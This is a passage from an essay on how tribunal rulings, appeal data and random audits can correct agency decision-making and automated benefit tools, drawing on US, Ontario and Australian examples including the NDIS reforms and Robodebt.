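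The analysis also showed where federal courts and the agency interpreted the agency's policies differently, which informed discussions about how to write them. Of all the uses of the data, this comes closest to source correction. If courts keep sending back the same kind of case from many of the agency's judges, the policy may be the problem, and retraining the judges won't fix it. Such analysis depends on recording courts' reasons consistently, which the agency once failed to do. GAO found in 2007 that two of the agency's offices recorded them under different headings.

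Gerald Ray, who helped run the Council's programme, took part of the idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Gerald Ray, Social Security Administration*, Kahneman told Ray that experts need a stable process, long experience with it, and feedback on how well they follow it. Without feedback, people doing the same job gradually start to do it differently.

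Ray and Lubbers report large gains in productivity and quality. Ray had helped build the programme he described, and the move to electronic files may account for part of the gains.

The quality checks at the Board of Veterans' Appeals provide a stricter test. Staff lawyers checked drafts at random, so Ho and colleagues could compare checked and unchecked decisions. Using data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016, they found that the checks had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

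Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that this probably resulted from how the Board designed the programme. The Board also used the checks to measure its "accuracy", and scoring well on that measure conflicted with correcting errors. Every error a checker reports lowers the score, so the office has a reason to define errors narrowly. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, the Stanford research institute SIEPR did not believe the 94% accuracy that the Board reported for 2018, when its output had risen 62% in a year, from 52,661 decisions to 85,288.

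*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion study of three agencies, found that the agencies had never been clear about what their quality checks were for. A later GAO audit found that the veterans' board was counting its common errors but still hadn't fully assessed what caused them.

The study with the stronger design therefore found no benefit, while the insiders' account reported a large one. But the veterans' lawyers wrote to judges about single drafts, while the Social Security analysts looked for patterns across many cases, which seems more likely to change policy. An agency with an automated tool should also be careful how it defines accuracy. If the care-hours agency defined it as getting the right total for the answers on the form, its tool would score 100%.

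### Measuring a tribunal's effect

It is hard to find out whether a tribunal improves the decisions it reviews. In *Evaluating the Impact of Remedial Authority*, Hoffman and Sossin (2016) searched extensively for a study that measured a tribunal's effect on the outside world and found none. Most of the work they found concerned how tribunals worked internally or what their users thought of them. The paper dates originally from 2009, so some work may have appeared since.

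Two health tribunals in Ontario use different remedies. One reviews how professional regulators handle complaints, for example about a doctor. It usually sends an inadequate investigation back to the regulator, and can add recommendations about wider problems. The other can order the province's health insurance plan to pay for a patient's treatment abroad. Although the two had shared a chairperson since 2008, comparing them would reveal little about the remedies, because an inadequate investigation and a refusal to pay for treatment are such different problems.

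Nor can researchers randomly give some people a tribunal and withhold it from others. Hoffman and Sossin suggest tracking stand-ins for the tribunal's ultimate goals, such as the quality of the original decisions or how much officials worry about a reversal, and comparing the results over time or with other places. They also warn that a tribunal that sets targets for itself may appear to favour whichever side helps it to meet them. An outside team could avoid this problem. (Sossin was a member of both tribunals.)

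An outside team could test the effect of the care-hours ruling fairly cheaply. It would compare the average award for new claimants with night-time seizures in the year before the ruling and the year after, and do the same for people with a different night-time need that the ruling didn't cover. If the first group's average rose from 20 hours to 29 and the second's from 20 to 21, the ruling would probably explain about eight of the first group's nine extra hours, because the second group's increase shows roughly what would have happened without it. The team would need medical records to identify the first group, because the old form didn't ask about seizures.

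### When the government changes the law instead

A government can also respond to a ruling by changing the law so that the ruling no longer applies. Falck (2025), in *The NDIS Transformation from Discretion to Rules*, calls one form of this "legislative rebuttal". It restructures a whole scheme so that courts and tribunals can no longer reason as they did before, whereas an ordinary amendment might reverse one interpretation of one section.

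Falck's example is the 2024 reform of Australia's disability scheme. The scheme had funded "reasonable and necessary" supports, and courts had insisted that the agency look closely at each person's circumstances. The reform turned guidelines into binding rules and listed supports that the scheme would not fund. In one 2025 case, the tribunal no longer had to ask whether naturopathy and yoga would help the applicant, because both were on the excluded list. In another, a man with severe vision impairment couldn't get physiotherapy for back pain because only his vision impairment had qualified him for the scheme.

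Even before the reform, the agency had limited the influence of tribunal decisions by settling cases just before the hearing. According to figures Falck cites, 7,532 appeals between 2019 and 2021 led to only 130 published decisions, or 1.7% (the article gives less than 1%). A settlement may give one participant everything they asked for, but other participants and the agency's own planners don't learn from it what the law requires. A parliamentary committee recommended publishing settlement outcomes, but the government refused.

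As the government introduced it in May, the bill that became the 2026 disability Act would have overridden at least four Federal Court decisions, according to the Justice and Equity Centre.

| Decision | What the court held | What the May bill proposed |
|---|---|---|
| *McGarrigle* (2017) | The agency must fully fund a support that is reasonable and necessary | Cuts can leave a person with less than the full cost |
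| *Davis* (2022) | A treatment that a person can't afford or reach doesn't keep them out of the scheme | It can keep them out |
| *Sutherland* (2026) | People don't have to show that other programmes can't meet their needs | Some people covered by other programmes can't join |
| *Eastham* (2026) | The agency must fund a need with several causes if a qualifying impairment is one of them | The need must arise "directly" from a qualifying impairment |

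*McGarrigle* had stood for nine years, but *Eastham* was only about three months old when the government introduced the bill.

Parliament is entitled to do this. It changed the law openly, whereas the Robodebt officials continued an unlawful scheme in private. The government also had respectable reasons. Falck mentions a participant whose package rose from $600 to $32,000 after skilled advocacy, which is hard to defend when others with similar needs have no advocate. Courts can also misjudge what Parliament wanted, and the government argued that rulings had "unintentionally expanded" the scheme. The Justice and Equity Centre replies that the government's own explanation of the 2024 law had supported the court's reading on the point in *Eastham*.

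Tribunals still have to interpret binding rules. Falck describes a case about swimming lessons, which the new rules exclude as recreation. The tribunal accepted that the scheme couldn't pay for an ordinary group lesson, but ordered it to pay the extra cost of the one-to-one teaching the applicant needed because of a disability.

Another of Falck's cases shows a danger in sending decisions back. Deayton won at the tribunal before the 2024 rules took effect, and the tribunal returned his case to the agency with directions to fund certain supports. The agency delayed until the new rules took effect, then argued that the rules prevented it from paying. The Federal Court rejected that argument in 2025. If the tribunal had put the supports into Deayton's plan itself, the agency would have had less opportunity to delay.

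### What kind of repair the fault needs

An agency that wants to correct its system has to work out what to change. False data are usually the simplest fault to fix, but correcting one record may not be enough. In Mr D's case, the department also needed to check how it recorded similar tribunal outcomes, because the same entry could trigger an automatic cancellation for somebody else.

With a written rule, the designers can choose the exact change and usually predict whom it will affect. They could have removed averaging from Robodebt, and they could add a question about seizures to the care-hours form.

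Changing a cut-off corrects some mistakes and creates others. Suppose a model scores claims from 0 to 100 and the agency pays those that score at least 60. A careful check of the 200 claims that score between 55 and 59 finds that 90 deserve payment. Lowering the cut-off to 55 would correct 90 wrong refusals and create 110 wrong awards. That would increase the total number of mistakes, but it would still be worthwhile if a wrong refusal did twice as much harm as a wrong award.

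Retraining means giving a machine learning model new or corrected examples and letting it adjust its calculations, so nobody chooses the exact change. One corrected case among 100,000 may have no effect, but giving that case a very large weight may change decisions about people in unrelated cases.

Retraining also can't make up for missing information. Twenty claimants might give identical answers on the care-hours form even though 19 of them need 20 hours and one, who has seizures, needs 32. A model trained on all 20 correct awards to predict the average would give everyone 20.6 hours. The claimant with seizures would still be 11.4 hours short, and the other 19 would each get slightly more than they need. Further successful appeals wouldn't fix this until the agency added a question about seizures to the form.

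### Why appeals can mislead a model

A model that learns from appeals can become less reliable, because people rarely appeal against a mistake in their favour. Suppose a model awards 1,000 benefit claims and refuses 1,000, and 100 decisions of each kind are wrong. All 100 people wrongly refused appeal and win, but nobody with a wrong award complains. The agency then updates its records and uses them to train the next model.

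| | Before the appeals | After the appeals | If every record were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as awards | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Recorded as refusals | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Wrong records | 200 | 100 | 0 |

The appeals have halved the number of wrong records but skewed the records towards awards. Before the appeals, wrong awards and wrong refusals cancelled out, so the overall award rate was correct at 50%. It is now 55%, and a model trained on these records will tend to award too many claims. A model trained only on the 100 corrections would be far worse, because every correction is an award and the model could match them all by awarding every claim.

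Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions affect which cases anyone checks. Some people might welcome a model that drifts towards awards, and an agency can reasonably decide that wrong refusals are worse than wrong awards, but it should make that choice deliberately. The drift could also alarm a government about costs, and Robodebt began as an attempt to recover overpayments.

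The bias can also run the other way. The US Appeals Council can review decisions that nobody has appealed, and Ray and Lubbers write that until recently it used this power mainly on awards. The results of those reviews would include many wrong awards and hardly any wrong refusals, so a model trained on them would probably become too strict.

The usual remedy is to check some decisions at random. Suppose, more realistically, that only 50 of the 100 people with wrong refusals appeal. The agency randomly picks one in ten of the decisions that nobody appealed, and a caseworker decides each one again without seeing the model's answer. On average, the caseworker will find five of the other 50 wrong refusals and ten of the 100 wrong awards.

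The agency then trains the next model on the checked cases, weighting each by 1 divided by its chance of being checked. An appealed case was certain to be checked, so it counts once. Each randomly chosen case had a one-in-ten chance, so it counts ten times. The weighted records contain 50 + (5 × 10) = 100 wrong refusals and 10 × 10 = 100 wrong awards, which matches the real numbers.

The match is exact only on average. By chance, the caseworker could easily find 4 or 16 wrong awards, and the agency would then estimate 40 or 160. A larger sample would reduce the uncertainty but cost more. The agency could save some money by checking more of the borderline cases and giving each a smaller weight.

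The caseworker also has to find out what is true, which for the care-hours tool means interviewing people and reading their medical records. People might be reluctant to cooperate if the check could reduce their award. The agency could promise not to cut or reclaim anyone's award because of a random check, and use the results only to improve the tool.

### Testing the repair and finding earlier mistakes

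A repair can introduce new faults, so software engineers keep a set of cases with known answers, called regression tests, and run all of them after every change. The care-hours agency could add the claimant's case to its set, with 32 hours as the expected answer.

Suppose the designers add a box for night-time seizures and give everybody who ticks it another 12 hours. The claimant's case now passes, but the collection also includes somebody with mild seizures whose specialist recommends an alarm and no extra care. The tool gives that person 12 hours too many. The designers would learn that they also need to ask whether the person needs somebody with them.

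The expected answers should come from tribunals or independent assessors. If the engineers copied them from the tool's old results, the expected answer for this claimant would still be 20 hours, and the repaired tool would fail the test. The agency should also hide some cases from the designers, who might otherwise adjust the tool until it passed the known tests but still got other people's cases wrong.

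A retrained model needs a broader check, because equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. The agency could run the old and new models on several thousand past claims and have staff examine a sample of the claims whose results changed. The new model isn't ready if most of the changes are unrelated to the fault the agency was trying to fix.

None of this helps if managers ignore the problems it reveals. A single test with 13 busy fortnights and 13 idle ones would have exposed the problem with averaging before Robodebt started, but legal advice had already exposed it in December 2014, and the scheme still went ahead.

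Once the new form works, the agency has to find the people the old one failed. It can't search its stored forms for night-time seizures, because they had no question about them. It could search doctors' letters instead. Reading 100,000 files by hand would take far too long, but current language models can do it cheaply, and staff could then contact the people identified. That would still miss claimants whose doctors never wrote to the agency, so it could also write to every claimant to ask whether they ever need somebody with them at night. The letters would cost very little compared with the care the agency might then have to provide.
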